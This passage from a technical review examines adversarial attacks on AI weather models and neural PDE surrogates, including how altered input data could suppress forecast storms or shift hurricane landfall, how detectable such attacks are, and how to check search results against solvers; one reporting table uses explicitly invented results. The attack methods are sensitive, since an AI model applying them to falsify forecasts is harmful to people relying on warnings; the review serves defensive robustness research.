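Drawing new noise in every round favors changes that work for many draws. Using both heavy and light noise also helps. When Imgrund and colleagues replaced this scheme with a single noise level, as in earlier attacks on diffusion models, the average effect fell to 59% of its original size for wind, 72% for temperature and 34% for rain.

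Tests of the attack covered 100 cities at random times in 2022 and used the median of five full GenCast forecasts. With the largest budget, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 m/s, the temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. It could also hide real events, removing Cyclone Amphan's heavy rain and a European heat wave from the forecasts and moving Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

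### How small the changes are

The attack on GenCast by Imgrund and colleagues can change all of the more than five million values in each input state, so the abstract is misleading when it says that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. The paper's percentages appear to describe how much the attack adds to the errors already present in the input, which are estimated from GenCast's 12-hour forecasts. Independent errors add as squares, so a change with a standard deviation of 7% of the existing error raises the total by $\sqrt{1+0.07^2}-1$, or about 0.25%, which is the largest budget in the paper. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) also gives the original code's limit as 0.07.

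To reach the threshold for extreme wind or heat, the attack had to raise the total error by about 0.08%, equivalent to changes about 4% as large as the existing error. Extreme rain took about 3%. These changes are small, but the limit applies to an average over the whole globe, so a change concentrated in 1% of the grid could be ten times as large there.

It is also uncertain whether one compromised satellite could produce such changes. Imgrund and colleagues limit the size of their changes using a satellite's estimated share of the observation errors, but they change the finished input grid directly. A forecasting center makes that grid by combining all its observations with an earlier forecast (data assimilation), so an attacker who controls one satellite can't freely choose the grid's values.

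#### Random noise and optimized changes

Arif and colleagues compare their attack on FourCastNet with the random noise used in the original FourCastNet paper. That paper added noise of 0.3 standard deviations to every input value and found that the average of many such forecasts stayed close to the forecast made without noise. The attack changed only the temperature 2 meters above the ground, and its total size was 0.565 times that of the noise. A version confined to a patch over South America was 0.105 times the size of the noise. Arif and colleagues conclude that optimized changes smaller than random noise can greatly alter a forecast.

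This comparison makes the attack look smaller than it is, because the noise covers all 20 variables and the attack only one. The typical change to each temperature value is

$$0.565\times0.3\times\sqrt{20}\approx0.76$$

standard deviations, or 2.5 times the noise. Deng and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 21 K for this variable in ERA5, so the typical change is about 16 K. The same calculation for the South American patch, which has 60,000 grid points, gives about 12 K. Meteorologists would probably notice either one.

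The noise test also averages many forecasts, which cancels much of the random variation, while the attack produces a single forecast. A fairer baseline would add random temperature changes of the same size in the same places and examine each forecast separately. As with the heat exchanger, even a perfect model would probably respond more to the optimized changes than to random ones.

This attack would be hard to check with a physics-based model. Most such models calculate the 2-meter temperature from values at the ground and in the lowest layer of air, so a tester would have to change those values too.

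#### Limiting changes by wavelet component

FABLE, the method of Deng and colleagues, controls the pattern of a change to the input as well as its size. It divides the input into blocks of two grid cells in latitude, two in longitude and two successive times. A Haar wavelet transform then replaces the eight values in each block with one average and seven kinds of difference. The search keeps the averages fixed, so if it raises one value in a block, it must lower others. It penalizes changes to the differences, most strongly for differences along a single direction, such as between two successive times, and least for those that alternate in latitude, longitude and time.

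FABLE keeps the large-scale weather pattern almost intact. In the FourCastNet temperature tests, it changed the input by an average of about 0.18 K, compared with 0.44 K for ALA, a similar attack that changes grid values directly. But the resulting forecast was further from the desired one, with a total error in the target area of 3.0 against ALA's 0.6, in standardized units. FABLE also caused more unwanted change outside the target area in this test (21.6 against 14.5), although Deng and colleagues say it consistently causes less.

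The penalty has a weight of only one millionth in the search objective, so the benefit may come mainly from leaving the block averages unchanged. FABLE's fine-grained changes can still alter contrasts between whole weather systems, because neighboring cells on a 5.6° grid are about 600 km apart at the equator.

### Could a forecasting center detect the attack?

Imgrund and colleagues examined whether a chi-square test for excess total variance in the errors would detect changes just large enough to produce an extreme forecast. It detected about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. They consider this a best case for the defender, because the test assumes that the normal variance is known exactly.

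The reported 3% detection rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate the defender accepts, which the paper doesn't give. With five million independent values, the measured variance has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/5{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.063%. An attack that raises the total error by 0.08% raises the variance by 0.16%, about 2.5 standard deviations. If the defender accepted a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would detect such an attack about 80% of the time. A detection rate of 3% would therefore require a much stricter threshold or far fewer independent values.

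A test of total variance also ignores where the changes are. If they were all in 1% of the grid, testing only that part would make the signal ten times as strong relative to random variation. But real input errors vary with place and weather, and errors at neighboring points are correlated, both of which make detection harder than the calculation suggests.

Deng and colleagues tried three general-purpose anomaly detectors on FABLE's temperature inputs. The most sensitive, an isolation forest, flagged 95% of the attacked inputs, but it also flagged about one clean input for every two attacked ones. The detector with the fewest false alarms flagged only 7% of the attacked inputs.

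### Evidence that some forecasts were wrong

One variable in the FABLE experiments, which Deng and colleagues call total incident solar radiation, lets researchers identify real mistakes without a physics-based model. Its maximum, an average of 1,290 W/m² over six hours, matches sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. That sunlight depends only on the date, time and location, so altering the input data can't change the correct answer.

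The attacks aimed to shift these forecasts by at least 3.1 million J/m², about 26 times the model's average error on clean inputs. The gradient-based methods came much closer to this goal than random noise did. The resulting shifts are therefore real errors. However, anyone can calculate the forecast quantity exactly from astronomy, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of actual weather.

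The evidence for GenCast is less direct. In the heat-wave experiment, the altered forecast had summer temperatures of only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which Imgrund and colleagues call unnatural. Ueyama and colleagues repeated the attack on 219 forecasts of extreme rain, changing only temperature and wind. It reduced rain in the target areas by 95% on average. In examples from India and Mozambique, the rain almost disappeared but did not increase nearby, although an increase would be expected if the winds had carried the moisture elsewhere. The largest changes were also high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle levels.

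Ueyama and colleagues then gave the same altered states to GraphCast, an AI model with a different architecture. GraphCast's forecast rainfall decreased in examples from India and Brazil, but not enough in one from Japan, so at least one of the models was wrong there. Agreement in the other cases is only weak evidence that the physics is correct, because both models learned from ERA5 and could share mistakes.

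In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked GraphCast and could control the forecast tracks of tropical cyclones, but the altered forecasts had unrealistic temperature and wind gradients and were blurrier than usual.

Ueyama and colleagues leave a rerun in a physics-based model to future work. They say this is difficult because such models need starting states in which wind, pressure and temperature are in balance, and a change that upsets this balance may quickly die out. That result would still be useful, because if a change dies out in a good physics-based model but grows into a hurricane in GenCast, GenCast is probably wrong.

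### Do AI models respond as physics-based models do?

The most direct test of this uses convection in a two-dimensional fluid heated from below, a much simpler problem than weather. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, trained four surrogates on the same simulations, including an FNO and an AFNO, the type of network in FourCastNet. They computed how sensitive the average temperature in a small region 20 steps later was to each earlier temperature and velocity value, and used an adjoint of the original solver to get the correct sensitivities.

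All four surrogates forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. Their sensitivities were much less accurate. In the table, a surrogate that didn't respond at all would have an error of 1, and a similarity of 1 means the pattern is exactly right.

| | Relative error of the sensitivities | Cosine similarity to the solver's sensitivities | Estimated solver response to the attack, as a share of the surrogate's |
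|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 0.6 | 0.8 | 100% |
| AFNO | 1.4 | 0.5 | 31% |
| FNO | 2 | 0.3 | 15% |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | 15% |

The last column is an estimate from the other two. Suppose an attacker makes the small change that raises the surrogate's forecast temperature fastest. If the surrogate's sensitivities are $r$ times as large overall as the solver's, with relative error $e$ and similarity $c$, then

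$$e^2=1+r^2-2rc$$

and the solver's temperature rises by $c/r$ times as much as the surrogate's. For the FNO, $r$ is about 2.1, so about 85% of the forecast change would be a mistake. For IFactFormer-RB, the solver would respond about as much as the surrogate. These estimates combine averages over many test cases, so they are rough.

Forecast accuracy didn't predict these differences. The Swin Transformer had the second-lowest forecast error, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the FNO, the least accurate forecaster. Chen and colleagues also ran larger changes through the solver and every surrogate. The surrogates' responses differed from the solver's by much more than nonlinear effects could explain, and IFactFormer-RB again did best. Models used for real weather could be better or worse, but the experiment shows how an attack that follows a surrogate's gradient can find mostly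 errors.

Baño-Medina and colleagues used SFNO, an AI weather model, to compute which changes to the starting state would most affect the winds of storm Xynthia 36 hours later. They compared the result with an earlier one from the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model. In both models, the winds were most sensitive to a narrow band of moist air west of Portugal, and the sensitivity patterns for temperature and wind were similar. But SFNO was also implausibly sensitive to the upper atmosphere and relied too heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure levels.

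Baño-Medina and colleagues changed SFNO's starting state by at most about 1 m/s in wind and 1 K in temperature. This raised or lowered the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in a storm where it exceeded 200 m²/s². SFNO's wind response resembled that of COAMPS, but its pressure response was smaller. They call their comparison of the models' sensitivities purely qualitative, because the models used different data, variables and grids. Each model also ran with its own change, so the experiment doesn't measure SFNO's error against a solver started from the same changed state.

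GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with neural networks, seem to do worse. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) examined the sensitivities of both models. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) summarizes the finding as unphysical behavior, especially in vertical cross-sections.

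*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested larger changes by inserting perfect values of one variable partway through a 60-day forecast. In two general-purpose models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, this corrected other variables in a physically sensible way. GraphCast performed worst and became unstable in one setting.

*Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) runs GraphCast and MPAS, a physics-based model, in the same data assimilation system, with MPAS set to a similar resolution of 120 km. This system is suitable for checking attacks on GraphCast. Researchers could pass altered observations through the assimilation step and then into both models. This would help with the problem of unbalanced starting states and show whether an attack still works when it alters observations rather than the finished grid.

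### When a correct model is still misled

None of this matters to an attacker who only wants a false forecast. False input data don't change the real weather, just as a falsified sensor reading doesn't change the real heat exchanger, so the fixed-reference error is the right measure for this threat. If false data lead a model to predict that a hurricane will miss New Orleans, people may not evacuate, however well the model follows the physics.

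Small changes to the starting state can also distort a physics-based forecast. In the earlier COAMPS study of Xynthia, changes no larger than the usual uncertainty in that state produced an even more extreme storm. Imgrund and colleagues argue that agencies should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. To justify treating AI models differently from physics-based ones, they would need to show that smaller or simpler changes can distort an AI forecast, but their study didn't attack a physics-based system for comparison.

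Agencies issue new forecasts from new observations every few hours, so an attacker would have to keep up the deception until people acted on it. If the model's weights were secret, the attacker would need a black-box search and could test only one altered input per forecast. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trials at 12-hour intervals would take about 500 days.

The cause of a false forecast determines which defence can work. One defence is to check every AI forecast of extreme weather against a physics-based one. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this would miss attacks that hide a storm, since no extreme forecast would trigger the check. Even if an agency checked every forecast, it would detect only attacks that exploit errors in the AI model. If the AI model follows the physics, a physics-based model that starts from the same false observations will give the same false forecast.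 To detect that kind of attack, the agency has to compare the observations with independent measurements.

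## Checking that a failure is real and how near it is to the worst

The attacks on the heat exchanger and weather models greatly changed the surrogates' outputs, but nobody ran a solver on the changed inputs, so it is hard to tell how much of each change was error. Running a solver is the first of five checks to make on any search result. The first two show whether the failure is real, and the other three help judge how rare it is and whether a worse one is likely.

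### Running the solver, then refining its grid

Checking whether a failure is real requires running the solver at the changed input and comparing the surrogate's error there with its error at the clean input and with the change in the solver's solution. If the surrogate's output changed a lot but its error barely grew, it followed the true solution and did not fail. If the solver crashes or returns nonsense, the search probably left the set of valid inputs, for example by making a permeability negative, and needs tighter limits. A substitute for the solver run, such as the nearest-field reference of 2022, can't show whether the failure is real.

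The relative error can rise simply because the true solution has become smaller. If the solution shrinks by half and the surrogate's absolute error stays the same, the relative error doubles. The absolute error is therefore worth reporting too.

Next, repeat the solver run with half the grid spacing and half the time step. A search maximizes the disagreement between surrogate and solver, so it also favors inputs on which the solver is wrong. For this reason, the solver's accuracy on clean inputs isn't enough. If the solver's error shrinks in proportion to the $p$-th power of the grid spacing, the error on the original grid is about

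$$\frac{2^p}{2^p-1}$$

times the difference between the two runs, which is twice the difference for $p=1$ and 1.33 times for $p=2$. Subtracting this from the surrogate's measured error gives a cautious estimate of its real error. If little or nothing is left, the search may have found a weakness in the solver.

Sun's Burgers solver uses 1,024 points on a periodic domain of length 2. At a viscosity of 0.001, a front between velocities of 0 and 1 rises from 10% to 90% of its height over a distance of about 0.009, or between four and five grid spacings. This grid resolves the front roughly, but a search that produces sharper fronts could make the reference solution unreliable.

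The refined input must represent the same function. For Burgers' equation, one can add the shorter waves that the finer grid allows and set their amplitudes to zero. For Darcy flow, one can split each cell into four with the same coefficient. Refinement matters especially for Darcy flow because Sun's solver averages the coefficients of neighboring cells. At the boundary between a cell with coefficient 3 and one with 12, this gives 7.5, while the harmonic mean, another common rule, gives 4.8. A single flipped cell is surrounded by such boundaries, so its effect depends partly on the rule.

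In a chaotic flow, the comparison has to use a time before the two solver runs separate.

### Random changes of equal size

The search should be compared with random changes of the same size, drawn from the same allowed set, and as numerous as the inputs the search tried. The comparison should use the largest random error, not the average. Roy and colleagues' heat-exchanger study compared 50 random changes with searches that used up to 6,000 predictions. Comparing at equal computing time would favor random changes even more. On Burgers, for example, one of Sun's full-gradient steps takes as long as 3.7 steps that only run the solver.

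When random changes to an input cause errors as large as those the search finds, the typical random error shows why. If most random changes cause large errors, the surrogate is inaccurate throughout the neighborhood, and ordinary noise will expose the problem. If only a few do, the search was probably too weak. When the search instead finds far larger errors than any random change causes, the failure is rare and matters mainly where an attacker or an optimizer might seek it out.

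*Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that small, structured input changes destabilize AI models in weather and climate, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, quantum chromodynamics (the physics of quarks) and wireless communications. A 2024 preprint by the same group, which includes the airfoil experiment described earlier, gives the design and numbers. In each field, Zhang and colleagues took a single step along the sign of the gradient and compared it with random noise that moved every value up or down by the same amount. The comparison is fair because the two methods match in both the size of the change and the number of trials.

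The FourCastNet experiment shifted each input by about 5% in forecasts from ten dates in 2018, and the gradient step caused larger errors than the noise. It changed the input again at every forecast step, so the result doesn't show the effect of a single false starting state. For a network that selects antenna beams, an input change of about 5% cut the data rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second. Only the methane experiment used a new reference calculation.

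The gradient step didn't always cause a larger error than random noise. In the quark model, whose only input is the temperature, random noise caused the larger error at 0.24 GeV. A full step along the gradient can overshoot the point where the error peaks.

### Other starts and a second method

If repeated searches from different starting changes end at very different errors, the search is unreliable and a worse input probably exists. The Good–Turing estimate from statistics roughly gives the chance that another search would end at a new peak in the error. If 20 searches reach eight peaks only once each, that chance is about 8/20, or 40%, although the new peak may be lower than the highest one already found.

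Agreement between searches from different starting points is encouraging, but they could all miss the same worse inputs. Running a second method that searches differently, such as CMA-ES after PGD, is a stronger test. If it finds a larger error, that error replaces the first result.

A search method that is best on average can still be matched or beaten on individual inputs. In Sun's Darcy experiments with 100 flips, searching for solver-referenced error with the full gradient gave the highest average error, but it outperformed the other searches on only 14 of 20 inputs. On the other six, a search with a simpler objective, such as maximizing the output change or the PDE residual, produced an equal or larger solver-referenced error. The safest approach is to run several searches on every input and keep the worst result.

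The measured error also depends on which clean inputs are attacked. At the largest Burgers budget, the error after Sun's strongest attack had a standard deviation of 86% of its mean across 50 inputs. Searching around only one or two inputs would therefore give a poor estimate of the error for the others.

### Error against budget

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the largest possible error can't fall as the budget grows. A falling curve means the search is failing or maximizing something other than this error. Sun's Burgers results include an example of each kind of curve. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the solver, averaged over 50 inputs and multiplied by a million.

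| Budget (plain L2 norm) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for output change | 102 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Search for solver-referenced error | 102 | 128 | 163 | 273 | 450 | 709 |

The search found inputs on which the surrogate's and the solver's outputs changed together, so the first row alone does not show that the surrogate is robust to all small changes.

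Zhang and colleagues' preprint contains another curve that can't show the worst case at every step size. They attacked a network that solves the Poisson equation with mostly random, untrained weights. Its mean squared error changed by 54% at a step size of 0.05, 5% at 0.15 and 38% at 0.3. They present the small changes in error as evidence of robustness, but a search allowed to change the input by any amount up to 0.15 could have reused the change of size 0.05, which moved the error by 54%. The preprint also gives the percentages without signs, so the error may have fallen in some cases.

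Starting each search from the best result at the next smaller budget prevents such dips. If the curve flattens, running a second method at the largest budget can help show whether the search is missing larger errors. A sudden jump in the curve is a reason to recheck the solver, since the larger budget may allow inputs that the solver can't handle.

### Why a failed search doesn't show safety

Let $E^*$ be the largest solver-referenced error within the budget. Every input a search tries has an error of at most $E^*$, so the largest error found is a lower bound on $E^*$. Such trials cannot give an upper bound, however many are run. A search that finds no failure shows only that the surrogate is accurate on the inputs tried.

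Random trials can put an upper bound on how often failures occur. If 5,000 random inputs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.06% of such inputs cause failure, though an attacker or optimizer may still find an input that does.

An upper bound on the surrogate's error requires knowing something about the untried inputs. Bemporad notes that the error found by a search is a guaranteed bound only if the search solves the maximization exactly. Otherwise, a bound requires knowing how fast the error can change with the input. If the surrogate's output changes by at most $K_F$ times the size of an input change, and the solver's by at most $K_G$ times, then the error at an untried input is at most $(K_F+K_G)\,d$ larger than the error at a tried input a distance $d$ away.

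This bound is usually far too pessimistic because it allows the outputs of the surrogate and solver to change in opposite directions. In Sun's Burgers experiment at a viscosity of 0.01, $K_F+K_G$ would be close to 3, but small input changes altered the error by at most 0.037 times their size.

### Proofs for very small Fourier neural operators

Formal verification can prove a property for every input in a given set. Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) did this for tiny FNOs in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*. On a fixed grid, the Fourier transform, the multiplication by learned weights and the inverse transform are all linear, so they combine into one large matrix. The only nonlinear part of these networks is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network can therefore be written exactly as a set of linear equations with if-then cases.

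They passed these equations to Z3, a logic solver, and asked whether any allowed input breaks a given rule. Z3 either returns such an input, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. The surrogates predict how a substance drifts, spreads and decays on a ring:

$$\partial_t u+v\,\partial_x u=D\,\partial_{xx}u-\lambda u$$

In a correct solution, the average concentration (the mass) never increases and no concentration becomes negative. A prediction that breaks either rule is wrong, with no need for a solver run to confirm it. The input values could range from 0 to 5, with a limit on the jump between neighboring points. When testing the second rule, they had to be at least 0.1.

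The study covered 10 models with 85 to 117 parameters, on grids of 8 to 32 points. Six were linear and four contained one layer of ReLUs. For comparison, Baheri and Laguna Peralta ran a gradient search with 10 starts of 100 steps each and tried 5,000 random inputs.

Z3 found a mass increase of more than 0.05 in all 10 models. On seven of them, it found a larger violation than the other two methods did, so those methods underestimated the worst error. Z3's violations on these seven were 1.1 to 1.6 times as large as the gradient search's and 1.2 to 2.5 times as large as the worst random ones.

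But the result is limited evidence about gradient search in general. Z3's advantage was clearest on the linear models, where the mass increase is a linear function of the input and the allowed inputs form a convex set. Every local maximum of such a problem is also a global maximum, so a well-tuned gradient search would reach it. The shortfall must come from too few steps or a poor projection, and Baheri and Laguna Peralta acknowledge that their gradient search was not the strongest possible. On the ReLU models, gradient search found mass increases of 0.58 to 0.66, while Z3's ranged from 0.12 to 0.64. On at least one model, Z3's violation was only about a fifth as large as the one gradient search found. The violation Z3 finds is also only a lower bound on the worst case, unless Z3 has proved that nothing worse exists.

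Z3 proved that two of the six linear models never violate the rule against negative concentrations on any allowed input, taking 0.1 and 2.3 seconds, and found violations in the other four. It found a violation in one of the four ReLU models and timed out on the other three. The gradient search found violations in all four ReLU models, including the three on which Z3 timed out.

Even a proof covers only the rule being checked. A surrogate that always returned zero would satisfy both rules and be useless. Bounding the surrogate's error would require encoding the solver as well. This may be possible for a linear equation with fixed coefficients, where the solver is also a matrix. It would be much harder for Burgers' equation, whose solver multiplies the velocity by its own slope at each of 1,000 time steps.

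The tested models are also much smaller than those in use. An FNO with 128 grid points and 32 channels needs a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in every layer, with about 17 million entries, while the largest matrix in the study was 64 × 64. Just 16 ReLUs allow 65,536 combinations of active and inactive units, and each layer of the larger model would have 4,096 ReLUs. The training was also unusual because it fitted only the last layer and left the others random.

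Baheri and Laguna Peralta also tried replacing the Fourier part of each layer with a constant. This let Z3 handle models with up to 3,249 parameters, and it proved all eight free of negative values within about two seconds. But these proofs apply only to the simplified networks, in which each output point depends only on the input at the same point, so they don't guarantee anything about the original FNOs. Baheri and Laguna Peralta suggest that verifiers built for neural networks may scale better than Z3.

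### What fixed stress tests add

Instead of searching for the worst change, a fixed stress test makes a planned one and measures what happens. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* uses five kinds of change:

- equation parameters outside the training range, such as a lower viscosity;
- new types of boundary or final conditions;
- a finer or coarser grid;
- longer forecasts, made by feeding predictions back in as inputs;
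- small perturbations of the input.

The study trained 50 copies each of an FNO, a DeepONet-style model and a convolutional neural operator (CNO) on five equations. The table shows how many times larger the error became under some of the tests, averaged over the copies. The Black–Scholes equation gives the price of a financial option, and its final condition is the payoff when the option expires.

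| | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, different grid | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| Poisson, small perturbations | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger, stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Navier–Stokes, longer forecast | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Navier–Stokes, small perturbations | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Black–Scholes, new type of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Black–Scholes, small perturbations | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

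On Navier–Stokes and Black–Scholes, the small perturbations barely increased the error, while a longer forecast or a new payoff multiplied it. Long forecasts fail because errors build up. If each step adds an error of at most $\eta$ and multiplies earlier errors by at most $L$, the error after $m$ steps is at most $\eta(1+L+\dots+L^{m-1})$. With $L=1.1$ and 20 steps, this bound is about $57\eta$. A search that examines only one step can't detect this buildup.

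Fixed tests can also miss failures. Their small perturbations were not chosen by a search, and on Navier–Stokes they raised the error by at most 5% on average. Sun's search on the same type of equation raised it more than sevenfold in one example. The models and sizes of change differ, so the gap is only suggestive. It is also unclear from the fixed-test paper whether the solver was run again on the perturbed inputs, so the perturbation rows may contain fixed-reference errors, which compare the model's output with the solution for the original input.

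The ratios can also mislead, because they favor models that are inaccurate to begin with. A model whose error rises from 0.5% to 9% has a ratio of 18, and one whose error rises from 20% to 21% has a ratio of 1.05, but the first is still more accurate under stress. On Poisson, for example, the CNO had the best ratios even though its ordinary error was the worst.

Rankings also change from one equation to the next. The CNO held up best on Poisson and worst under new Black–Scholes payoffs. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that failure patterns differ between scientific fields, so they call for separate tests in each. A surrogate's results on a benchmark equation therefore don't show how it will behave on another problem. Researchers can combine stress tests and searches by using the stress-test inputs as the clean inputs for a search.

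### A reporting list

The left column lists the information a reader needs to judge a search. The right column gives an example for a Burgers surrogate. The solver settings are close to Sun's, but all the results are invented. At the speeds Sun measured, the searches and random trials at the largest budget would take about half an hour on one GPU.

| What to report | Illustration (invented results) |
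|---|---|
| Surrogate and ordinary test error | FNO for Burgers' equation at a viscosity of 0.001; mean relative L2 error of 1.8% on 200 test inputs |
| Solver | Fourier method, 1,024 points on a ring of length 2, 1,000 time steps up to time one |
| What may change | Initial velocity only, by adding the 32 longest waves (64 amplitudes) |
| Budget | Root-mean-square change of 0.016, about 3% of the size of a typical input |
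| What the search maximized | Solver-referenced error, using the gradients of surrogate and solver |
| Effort | PGD from 50 clean inputs, with 20 random starts of 100 steps for each |
| Worst result | Relative error rose from 1.9% to 6.1%, and root-mean-square error from 0.0095 to 0.031 |
| Changes in the two outputs | Surrogate 3.4%, solver 3.5% |
| Other clean inputs | Median of the 50 largest errors: 3.2% |
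| Finer grid | 2,048 points and half the time step changed the solver's solution by 0.2% |
| Random changes | Worst of 2,000 with the same waves and size, on the same clean input: 2.3% |
| Other starts | 9 of 20 ended with an error above 6.0% |
| Second method | CMA-ES with 2,000 solver runs reached 5.4% |
| Error against budget | 1.9%, 2.6%, 3.7% and 6.1% at budgets of 0, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.016 |
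| Conclusion | Within this budget, the error can reach at least about 5.9%. The maximum is unknown, and the search didn't cover shorter waves. |
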